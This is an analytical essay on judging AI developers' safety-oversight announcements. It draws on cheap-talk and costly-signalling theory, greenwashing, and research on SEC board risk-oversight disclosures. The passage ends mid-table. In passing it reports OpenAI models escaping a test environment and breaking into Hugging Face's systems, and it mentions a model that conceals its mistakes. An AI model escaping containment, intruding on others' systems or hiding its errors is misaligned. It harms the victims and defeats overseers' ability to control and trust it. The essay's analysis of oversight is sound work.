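# Board Risk-Oversight Disclosures and Greenwashing as Guides to Reading AI Developers' Safety Announcements

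## What AI developers say about their own safety oversight, and what outsiders cannot see

Companies that build the most capable AI models regularly publish safety announcements, which are statements about how they review those models, what safeguards they add and when they hold a model back. Many mention an oversight body, meaning a board, a board committee, a trust or an internal group that, by the company's account, reviews or controls risky decisions. For example, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*, dated September 16, 2024, reported that the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether the o1 model was fit for launch, "as well as the results of safety evaluations".

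Even if all of that is accurate, a reader cannot tell whether the committee was satisfied with what it saw. Such an announcement can contain six separate claims, and OpenAI made some of them far more firmly than others.

| Kind of claim | What OpenAI published in September 2024 |
|---|---|
| The body exists | Four named members, with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as chair |
| It met | A 90-day review of the company's safety processes, and the review of o1; no meeting dates |
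| It has authority to stop a release | Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns |
| What it saw | o1's launch criteria and evaluation results, in unknown detail |
| What it decided | Nothing on o1 |
| Whether anything changed | Nothing on o1; recommendations in five areas for the company at large, which OpenAI said it was adopting |

The last two rows matter most to outsiders, and for o1 they are blank. The company-wide recommendations have some value, since one changed the committee itself. Others were less firm, with OpenAI promising to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing and to look for more ways to explain its safety work.

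In 2024, readers learned of an oversight body but not of any outcome, and a more recent document has the opposite gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, opens with seven points on the safety of the launch, none of which mentions an oversight body. Further down, OpenAI reports that it paused internal work with Astra models that fell short of new safeguards until staff could bring that work into line. Reporting an outcome like this is more useful than naming a body, because a pause delays work and leaves traces that somebody could later check.

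### The oversight bodies

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, a published policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI describes the group as a cross-functional set of its own leaders who recommend safeguards. The group advises the people who make the decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the group as "making recommendations to leadership".

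OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company added in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, gives the group a similar role. The group's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk. A model whose risk falls within acceptable levels "may be approved" for continued development. OpenAI does not name the approver in that passage, and it refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

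The Safety and Security Committee sits higher, and it has kept its name through three quite different forms. When OpenAI (2024) set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that it "will become" an independent oversight committee, and the new list of members did not include Altman. The same post reported that the committee had already reviewed o1, so Altman was apparently still a member during that review.

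The committee took its third form in October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, including the power to halt a model's release. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, to join Kolter on the committee. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, they are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so any other director on the committee also helps to direct the company it oversees.

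Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees elect a majority of the directors and may not directly own Anthropic stock. Their main power is therefore to choose who sits on the board, rather than to veto a particular model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works through internal councils. In 2025 these included a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks), both led by the company's own executives.

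Public announcements may not name every body that oversees safety. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They addressed their protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the advisory group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, as holders of "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

### What stays private

Outsiders cannot see these bodies' minutes, their disagreements or the proposals they rejected. One committee might spend a week on the evaluation results and make the company retrain the model, while another hears a half-hour presentation and asks for no changes. Both companies can truthfully announce that the committee reviewed the results.

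The clearest public evidence of what OpenAI's committee has done is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive. The coalition Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and he said the committee's questions ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. This is decent evidence that the committee works, and much better evidence than the sentence about o1, but the coalition still lacks details of when and why the committee used its power. Kolter also testified that nobody pushed back, which could equally mean that management accepts the committee's authority or that the committee asks only for what management is already willing to give.

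Not For Private Gain list other things that OpenAI has not disclosed. The company has not published how it interprets "safety and security", although the committee's right of approval covers only decisions under that heading. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. Nor do outsiders know what the committee had heard about earlier containment failures before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. (The victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

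Even the first row of the table, whether an oversight body exists, is less simple than it looks, because such a body depends on other people for its evidence and those people can move elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gives the case for such a change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and go no further. That may be right, but an outsider who reads that the committee still reviews every major release cannot tell whether the evidence it receives has got better or worse.

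Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is weak evidence about those practices, and what the committee does with its new member matters more than the appointment.

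### Constraint and reputation

Real constraint is oversight that changes, or would change, a decision that management would otherwise make. Reputation management consists of statements that mainly affect how outsiders see the company rather than what it does. A committee that constrains managers can go years without refusing anything, because managers who know it will refuse a badly tested model test the model properly before they ask. An unbroken record of approvals therefore does not show that a committee is idle.

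One statement can serve both purposes, and many probably do. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the company cancelled the release after internal testing raised concerns about safety and alignment. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) said the model was likely to face delays. Either way, a planned release did not go ahead, and the o1 announcement lacked this kind of fact.

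The news was also useful to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* records that California's attorney general had by then announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and a company under investigation benefits from a story in which it stops its own product. The benefit to OpenAI's reputation doesn't make the safety concerns less real, but it cannot settle whether they kept the model from being released. A sceptic would need some other reason to think that OpenAI would have held the model back anyway, for instance that it was a disappointing product.

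### How far a statement should move a reader

What a reader needs is a way to say how much a given announcement is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supplies one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds, before seeing the statement, that the company is really constrained. The posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often constrained companies make that statement than unconstrained ones. If both kinds make it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the statement doesn't change the odds, even if it is true.

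In an invented example, a reader at first thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's oversight is real. Suppose 95% of companies with real oversight would announce that their committee reviewed a release, and so would 90% of companies without it, because the sentence is easy to write and looks good. The announcement multiplies the reader's odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the 50% to 51%. Now suppose that in a given year 20% of companies with real oversight report withdrawing a finished model on safety grounds, and 4% of companies without it do. That report multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the 50% to 83%. A more suspicious reader who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would give the report the same weight but reach only 5 to 4, or about 56%.

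In the first example, 5% of constrained companies and 10% of unconstrained ones leave the sentence out, so its absence has a ratio of one half. The absence of standard wording can therefore be informative even when its presence means almost nothing.

Repeating an announcement adds very little evidence. A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of ten similar announcements only if each one is fresh evidence, meaning that the first nine do not already predict the tenth. If a communications department reuses the same paragraph for ten launches, the ten announcements together count as one piece of evidence.

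The formula also treats companies as either constrained or not. A committee might constrain a company's decisions about biological weapons but have no power over launch dates, so it is better to estimate the odds for a particular kind of decision.

### Where the evidence can come from

Nobody can yet estimate these ratios from AI developers alone. There are only a few developers, they have been making such announcements for only a few years, and outsiders have hardly ever seen the internal records behind one. It therefore makes sense to look at fields where researchers have had more evidence. Listed companies describe in their annual filings how their boards oversee risk, and researchers can compare those descriptions with what the companies did afterwards. They can also compare companies' environmental claims with their pollution records. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies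 when to believe a better-informed party who wants to be believed. It can help even where data are missing, because it starts from what a company would lose by making an empty statement. In all three fields, as with OpenAI and o1, insiders know things that outsiders don't and gain from making a good impression. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with access to a chimney can measure its emissions, while no instrument records how close a company came to releasing a dangerous model.

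The term "safetywashing" is adapted from "greenwashing", which means giving a better impression of environmental conduct than the facts support. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term for the same practice applied to AI safety, and expected the practice to become more common as the field attracted money and attention. Scholl's main example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl reported that Chevron spent little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it, but warned readers that the figures came from a book hostile to the company. The harm in such conduct lies in the gap between impression and fact, though the conduct can still do some good. Scholl gave the example of hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, which make the hotel look good and probably save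 a little water.

In the comments under Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, described a questionnaire that requires authors who claim their paper reduces existential risk from AI to explain how. A commenter called Bird Concept replied that at that level of abstraction one can find some way in which most AI papers help, "basically regardless of whether it actually does", which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a specific written claim at least gives critics something to attack, whereas a claim made in conversation can change with the audience. Both may be right. A completed questionnaire is poor evidence when it first appears, but it becomes better evidence if people later check the answers and the authors knew beforehand that the answers would be checked.

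## Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send, that nobody can verify and that carries no penalty if it is false. A questionnaire that nobody will check is one example, and many statements of the form "our safety process is robust" are others. According to economic theory, cheap talk can carry some information when the sender and the reader want roughly the same thing, though claims about the sender's own quality often carry none.

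### How much cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, in this case the quality of a company's safety oversight, *t*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as it could be). The sender chooses a message, and the receiver responds with an action, *a*. The receiver could be a regulator deciding how far to trust the company. Sending the message has no cost, so the message matters only through its effect on the receiver's action.

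In the simplest version, every value of *t* is equally likely beforehand. The receiver wants the action *a* to match the truth *t* and loses (*a* − *t*)². The sender wants the action to be higher than the truth by *b*, the bias between their aims, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². With *b* = 0.1, a company whose oversight deserves 0.5 would most like the regulator to act as though it deserved 0.6.

Exact reports cannot stay credible with even this small bias. If the regulator believed every figure, the company at 0.5 would report 0.6. A regulator who expected that would subtract 0.1, the company would then report 0.7, and so on. Vague reports can stay credible, because a company that wants to exaggerate then has to do so by a large amount, which may be more than it wants.

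Suppose there are just two messages, "we have serious gaps" and "our process is robust", and companies switch from one to the other at some cutoff *c*. The regulator answers each message with the average quality of the companies that send it, which is *c*/2 for the lower message and (1 + *c*)/2 for the upper one. A company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between them, so its ideal action, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two answers:

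*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*) / 4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the regulator's two answers are 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.2 wants an answer of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits to the gaps. A company at 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it calls its process robust.

With a bias of *b* = 0.1, there is no room for a third message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that each cutoff equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*, so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. At *b* = 0.1 the step is 0.4, so three intervals would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range has length 1. At *b* = 0.25 the step is 1, so not even two intervals fit, and at that bias or above the sender conveys nothing. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*,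 shows that in general *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, so a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

Allowing two messages instead of none cuts the regulator's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. The company gains too, because its average loss equals the regulator's error plus a constant, *b*². It would therefore benefit from being able to make more precise statements and be believed, but its bias prevents that. It is also always possible that readers ignore every message, so companies have no reason to choose their words carefully. Economists call this outcome babbling.

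"Our process is robust" is the wide upper message. *Cheap Talk*, Smith's Stanford lecture on corporate disclosure, gives a close equivalent from business, a manager who reports that "the project is going well" without details. In the example, every company from 0.3 to 1 uses the phrase. Suppose only those above 0.8 have oversight that really constrains them. All of these send the upper message, and so do 62.5% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6. A reader who initially put the probability of real constraint at 20% should raise it to about 29%. The lower message is much more precise, since only companies between 0 and 0.3 send it, and none of them has real constraint.

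Even this probably overstates how informative AI developers' announcements are. A bias of 0.1 means that a company at 0.5 would rather be rated 0.6 than 0.9, but few companies would prefer the lower rating. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that talk can be informative only if different kinds of sender want different responses, and that this rules out informative cheap talk about quality. If one message earned a better rating than another, every company would send it, and readers could not use it to tell better companies from worse ones.

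A developer might have reasons not to want too good a reputation. Customers could rely on its model for work it cannot safely do, and the eventual scandal would be worse. But these consequences come late and may never come, so a reader should usually treat a bare claim of good oversight as having a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A comparison can be more credible than praise. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller praises both, the chance of a sale stays at one half. If the seller names the better one, the chance rises to two thirds, and the buyer can believe the advice because the seller does not mind which one sells. Likewise, a developer is more credible when it says its safeguards against biological misuse are stronger than those against hacking than when it praises both. But Wolitzky points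 out that even a slight preference for one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A developer has such a preference if regulators worry most about biology.

Not all of a developer's communication is about its own quality. In their work on cheap talk, the economists Farrell and Rabin suspected that most information sharing does not depend on costly signals. A developer that tells its customers how to report a dangerous fault wants them to understand, so they can take the instructions at face value.

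### When a cost makes a statement informative

When a company's statements are not credible, its actions may still be informative, provided that they cost more for companies with something to hide. This idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which job applicants send the signals. A Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Applicants can acquire an amount of education, *y*, which does not affect their productivity in the example. Counting both effort and money, this education costs Group I members *y* and Group II members *y*/2.

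Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Members of Group I will not get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. Members of Group II will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are better is then correct.

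The extra wage, 1, lies between what the requirement costs the better workers and what it costs the others. For safety announcements, let *B* be the benefit to a company's reputation when outsiders believe that its oversight is real. An action separates the two kinds of company if

cost to a constrained company < *B* < cost to an unconstrained company

Suppose, as an invented example, that delaying a launch by two weeks "for further safety testing" costs either kind of company $40 million in sales. The constrained company will act on the test results, which saves it $25 million in repairs after the launch, so its net cost is $15 million. The unconstrained company will ignore the results, so it saves nothing and bears the full $40 million. If *B* is $25 million, the constrained company gains $10 million by delaying, while the unconstrained one would lose $15 million. Only the constrained company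 delays, so outsiders can infer from a delay that the company is constrained.

The same delay can stop distinguishing the two kinds of company when *B* changes. If the company is about to sell shares or bid for a government contract, *B* might be $60 million, and both kinds will delay. If nobody is paying attention and *B* is $5 million, neither kind will delay just to impress outsiders. The cost of delaying can also change. A company that lacks the computer chips to serve its new model gives up almost nothing by waiting two weeks, so its announcement of a safety delay is nearly cheap talk. The outsider needs to know what the delay cost that company at that time, and a headline figure for lost sales is not enough to establish this.

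A cost that is the same for every company usually fails as a signal, however large it is. Economists call paying such a cost "burning money." It can still be informative if honest and dishonest companies place different values on being believed. For example, a company that expects its oversight to hold up for ten years may gain more from a good reputation than one that expects to be found out within two.

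Spence's model fits AI developers badly in two ways. First, employers in the model eventually find out how good their workers are and correct their beliefs. Outsiders seldom learn whether a developer's oversight body changed anything, so a mistaken belief about what a delay means could last for years. Second, job applicants in the model are numerous and rarely enter the market, so they have no reason to build a reputation for honest reporting, whereas AI developers are few and publish constantly. Reputation could therefore help make developers' statements credible, as signaling costs do in Spence's model, if later events exposed false statements often enough.

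Signalling can also be wasteful. With *y\** at 1.5, a member of Group II ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If the two groups are of equal size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5, so even Group II would be better off without signalling. Similarly, if the public came to expect four-week delays instead of two-week ones, careful companies would pay more without becoming any more careful.

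### Penalties that only liars pay

A signal doesn't have to hurt the honest sender. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their intentions, makes the point clearly: what matters is the cost to a hypothetical dishonest sender. A company could therefore make a believable statement for free if a false version would bring a large enough penalty. With a probability *p* that somebody detects the lie and a penalty *F*, lying does not pay when

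*p* × *F* > *B*

If *B* is $25 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter a lie. If an outside assessor working inside the company raises the chance of detection to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $50 million. A fine smaller than *B* cannot deter a lie by itself, even when detection is certain.

Honest companies pay nothing only if investigators never blame them by mistake. If the penalty is $300 million and investigators wrongly condemn 2% of true statements, each true statement has an expected cost of $6 million. That is well below *B*, so the arrangement still works, but a much higher error rate would lead honest companies to keep quiet.

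The penalty condition also explains why wording matters. Nobody can show that "our process is robust" is false, so *p* is close to zero and the size of *F* is irrelevant. Minutes or a witness could contradict "The committee met on June 3 and refused the release." A company that chooses the second sentence risks a penalty it could easily have avoided, which is some evidence that the sentence is true.

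Real penalties for lying tend to be neither zero nor overwhelming. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models these intermediate cases by assuming that a sender loses more the further its claim is from the truth. The loss might come from random audits, the work of falsifying figures or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender still exaggerates. Receivers expect this and discount the claims, so they are not systematically fooled, but a sender that told the truth would look worse than it is. Senders at the lower end reveal their quality through the size of their claims, while those at the top cluster on the highest claims, so receivers cannot fully tell them apart. As the losses from lying grow, claims move closer to the truth.

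If safety announcements work this way, a developer that calls its oversight "adequate" when every other developer calls its own "rigorous" will suffer for its restraint. Readers should compare a claim with what other developers usually say, since the dictionary meaning of the words is a poor guide.

### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used four categories of cost that Quek had set out for international relations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek sorted costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and whether they depend on the sender keeping its word.

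Quek also tested how people respond to each kind, in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had cost the first country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. The table gives the average ratings, along with AI examples from the CSET report.

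| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example | Rating at cost 0 / 2 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does afterwards | Building facilities for testing models | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
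| Reducible | Now, but it can earn the cost back by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |

Small costs did not make a threat more believable in three of the four experiments. Quek suggests this is because a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. In the fourth experiment, which tested reducible costs, ratings rose at each step. For instalment costs, the difference between a no-cost threat and a high-cost one was too small to rule out chance.

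These ratings measure what people believed about imaginary countries, so they cannot show which signals deserve belief. The wording of the scenarios must also have mattered a good deal, because a zero-cost threat is the same in all four experiments, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. So comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

The separating condition is a better guide to what each kind of cost is worth. Tying hands works through the penalty for lying, so a public commitment is only as good as the chance that someone will notice a breach and penalize the company. An expensive testing facility costs the same to build whether the company heeds the results or ignores them, so it is better evidence of wealth than of restraint, unless a careful company also gets more use out of it. Quek points out that a sender may stop meeting instalment costs. An agreement to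 give outside evaluators access for three years means less if the company can cancel it after three months, so it may need a second commitment that keeps the company from cancelling.

Reducible costs fit the condition most naturally, because a company that behaves as promised gets some of its money back. In the invented example of the two-week delay, the constrained company recovered $25 million because it acted on what the tests found.

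One of the three case studies in the CSET report examined the release of large language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, other companies hurried to respond. Anthropic had a comparable model, Claude, but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost and argued that accepting it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It contrasted this restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the criticism of OpenAI more striking but doesn't strengthen the argument.

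Anthropic's delay was a good signal if an unconstrained company in its position would have launched at once and taken the early customers, but it showed little if that company would have waited anyway because it lacked staff or computing power. CSET's own *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

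The evidence is also weaker because it is old. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperation is a poor guide to its later conduct, because the state may be cooperating only while others are strong enough to constrain it. The same reasoning applies to a rising company, so what Anthropic gave up as a small firm with no public product is modest evidence of what it would give up as a leading developer.

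### Warnings that double as advertising

Confessions are usually the easiest kind of cheap talk to believe, because a company that wants to look good gains nothing by pretending to be worse than it is. Wolitzky mentions this as a reason to expect that senders at the bottom of the range can make themselves understood. A developer's warning that its own model is dangerous looks like a confession, but the developer may gain from it, because customers and investors may want a model that is dangerous because it is very good at something.

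The problem became acute in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland centre CPPPE, Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for a broad release. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Other developers were also restricting access. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of a TIME article with the same title, mentions limits on GPT-Rosalind as well as Mythos because of worries about biological research and cybersecurity.

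On the sceptical reading, a danger warning has an advertising value, *A*, on top of the value of a reputation for caution, *B*. An unconstrained company will then withhold its model whenever *A* + *B* exceeds the sales it gives up. In the earlier example, with *B* at $25 million and a cost of $40 million, an advertising value of just over $15 million is enough to make it withhold. Readers could still learn about the model's power from the announcement, but not about the company's restraint.

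*AI's Brokenomics*, an essay hostile to the industry, takes roughly this view. It accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having sold models for years through "completely fantastical scaremongering", and it observes that Mythos was "too powerful to release" only until June 2. The accusation about motive may or may not be fair, but the short restriction is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because a sincere company would also widen access once defenders had repaired the worst flaws or once it had built better safeguards. The timing would count against Anthropic only if sales explained it better than progress on safety did.

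A better argument for the sceptics is that a developer can still benefit from a model it withholds from the public. It can use the model for its own research and offer it to chosen partners, who may value it more because their competitors don't have it. In that case, the lost public sales overstate the developer's sacrifice, perhaps by a lot.

However, a reputation for building dangerous things can be very expensive, with results that no advertising campaign would aim for. The same essay reports a US government order concerning foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the net effect was to "abruptly disable" the models for all its customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, at the end of June, after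 repeated policy changes.

The order is good evidence that warning of danger can be costly, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives in April. A signal's credibility depends on the costs the sender expected when sending it, and Anthropic may not have foreseen that the government would act, or may have thought it unlikely. It is also unclear how far the company's warnings prompted the restrictions, since officials might have worried about the models anyway. Warnings issued after June 2026 deserve somewhat more weight than earlier ones because every developer now knows what the government might do.

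Staff have expressed similar fears in private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the debate inside the two companies ranges from whether to keep future models for internal use only to whether to train new ones at all. These private fears make it hard to believe that the warnings were invented for marketing. They do not show that the companies will act on the warnings, and employees who own shares in a developer also benefit when outsiders think its models are powerful. Deciding not to train a model would be a much stronger signal than keeping it for internal use, because the company could not then use the model in private.

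Outsiders need to judge whether a company that did not care about the danger would have issued the same warning, and the kind of danger is a useful clue. Saying that a model is extraordinarily good at finding security flaws is flattering, but admitting that it conceals its mistakes and that the developer does not know how to stop it is bad for sales, because customers want a model they can rely on. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over alignment, is therefore harder to dismiss as advertising than a warning about hacking ability would be. Yoder identifies a related difficulty between states, where observers often cannot tell which issue lies behind a cooperative act. Similarly, when a developer announces a pause "for safety" without naming the problem, readers may assume it is one that flatters the model.

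Whether a company publicized a delay also helps readers judge it, because an unannounced delay cannot be advertising. The two formal delays that Zico Kolter described in court are valuable evidence partly because OpenAI had not used them to promote anything, although witnesses in a lawsuit have their own incentives.

How much a claim conveys can also depend on who else hears it. Smith's lecture describes a model by Gigler (1994) in which a company wants investors to believe that demand for its product is high, but does not want its rivals to believe it, because they would then produce more. Anything it tells either audience in private conveys nothing. A public statement to both can be informative, as long as neither audience matters overwhelmingly more than the other. A danger warning works in a similar way when investors take it as a sign that a model is powerful and regulators take it as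 a reason to restrict the model. A developer that gives regulators the same alarming account it gives investors, and accepts the restrictions that follow, is taking a risk that a mere advertiser would avoid. One that describes its model as a historic danger in public but as an ordinary product in meetings with officials is probably advertising.

The conditions for ending a restriction may be the easiest thing to check. A developer can state in advance what must be true before it releases the model, for example that named partners have repaired a certain class of flaw or that outside testers have failed to get past the new safeguards. If a competitor launches something similar and the developer releases its model before meeting those conditions, outsiders will learn that the competitor mattered more to the developer than the danger did.

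## What listed companies disclose about board risk oversight

Since 2010, US public companies have had to tell shareholders every year how the board oversees risk. These statements share a weakness with AI developers' safety announcements, because the company chooses the wording and outsiders can't watch the meetings. But thousands of companies write them, and researchers were once able to compare some companies' statements with private assessments by assessors who had seen more than the public.

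### A rule that leaves the content to companies

Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe how far its board is involved in overseeing risk, for example by explaining how the directors do this, and how this affects the way the board is led. The description goes in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote at the company's annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the requirement in December 2009, after the financial crisis, as one of several new rules in its *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements*.

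Item 407(h) does not require a board to do anything about risk, and it does not specify which facts a company must disclose. Other parts of Item 407 are much stricter. eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires a company to report how many times its board met and to name any director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings. The company must also report how often its audit, nominating and compensation committees met, but not how often a risk committee did. It can therefore satisfy Item 407(h) without disclosing whether its risk committee met, what the committee saw or whether it changed anything.

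*Examining the Effects of Varying Levels of Similar or Dissimilar Detail* (Demek, 2014) describes two objections to the proposal. Some critics thought the statements would be too alike to mean anything, while others feared that detailed descriptions would give investors a false sense of comfort.

The first statements gave some support to critics who complained that companies' disclosures were too alike. In April 2010 the law firm Akin Gump read the statements of 50 large companies chosen at random. NC State ERM Initiative's *A Survey of Recent Proxy Statement Disclosures* reports that 54% of the companies used the term "enterprise risk management", meaning a company-wide approach to risk, and 52% wrote that the board and its committees shared responsibility for oversight. Another 24% explained that management manages risk while the board oversees it. Together, these common statements describe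 a company where managers handle risk from day to day, the board oversees them, committees help in their own areas and the approach to risk is enterprise-wide. This is boilerplate, because it would be equally true of almost any large company.

In 2022 the SEC's staff sent three dozen letters asking companies to improve their statements on board risk oversight, according to *Staff Comments* (2023), which cites a memo from the law firm Orrick. *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure* (Shannon, 2023) reproduces some of the wording, including several good questions. The staff asked whether an independent chair could make the board consider a risk or overrule the chief executive on one. They also asked how far ahead the board looks, whether it consults outside experts and who the chief compliance officer reports to.

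However, in the comments that Shannon reproduces, the staff never asked for an example of the board overruling anyone. A company could reply that its chair may overrule the chief executive without disclosing that no chair ever has. The staff generally wanted changes only in future filings and stressed that they were not trying to influence how companies organise their boards.

The letters did not end the use of standard formats. Jenkins (2026), in *Risk Management*, reports that Labrador, a firm that advises companies on disclosure, reviewed 2025 proxy statements and concluded that they had become formulaic. They typically begin with a chart showing which committee oversees which risk, then describe the company's risk management programme and end with the board's role in a few major risks. Companies that share this layout can still disclose different content, since they can fill in the chart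 differently. But the chart shows who is responsible for a risk, which is usually the least informative thing a company can disclose about it.

### Comparing the statements with private scores

The best test of whether these statements mean anything is *Are required SEC proxy disclosures about the board's role in risk oversight substantive?* (Beasley, Branson and colleagues, 2020), which compares proxy statements with grades from the credit-rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P). When S&P judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, it grades the company's "management and governance" as strong, satisfactory, fair or weak. Its analysts visit companies, question managers and can obtain agendas and minutes of meetings. S&P does not publish these grades, but it gave the researchers those for 2015 on condition that individual grades stayed anonymous.

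S&P's grade combines 15 factors. Analysts mark the eight management factors positive, neutral or negative. The seven governance factors can only be neutral or negative, because S&P thinks a good board cannot make up for a weak business. A strong grade requires at least five positive management marks and no negative marks in either group.

Beasley and colleagues began with 81 strong firms and matched them by industry with 81 satisfactory and 81 fair ones, for a total of 243. They left out weak firms because only seven had the necessary data. Two researchers separately read each firm's statement and recorded which of 11 elements of risk oversight it mentioned. They measured a statement's specificity by the number of elements it mentioned and its length by the number of words.

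The table gives the share of firms that mentioned each element. The last column gives a likelihood ratio, which is the share of strong firms that mentioned the element divided by the share of satisfactory firms that did, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Element in the proxy statement | Strong | Satisfactory | Fair | Ratio, strong to satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board is responsible for risk oversight | 94% | 88% | 89% | 1.07 |
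| The board delegates oversight to a committee | 53% | 47% | 48% | 1.13 |
| A particular executive leads risk management | 21% | 19% | 14% | 1.13 |
| Management has its own risk committee | 28% | 14% | 11% | 2.09 |
| Particular managers own particular risks | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2.00 |
| The board receives a report on top risks | 72% | 46% | 48% | 1.57 |
| That report comes at least once a year | 54% | 38% | 28% | 1.42 |
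| The risk process covers strategic risks | 56% | 49% | 53% | 1.13 |
| The risk process feeds into strategic planning | 46% | 31% | 44% | 1.48 |
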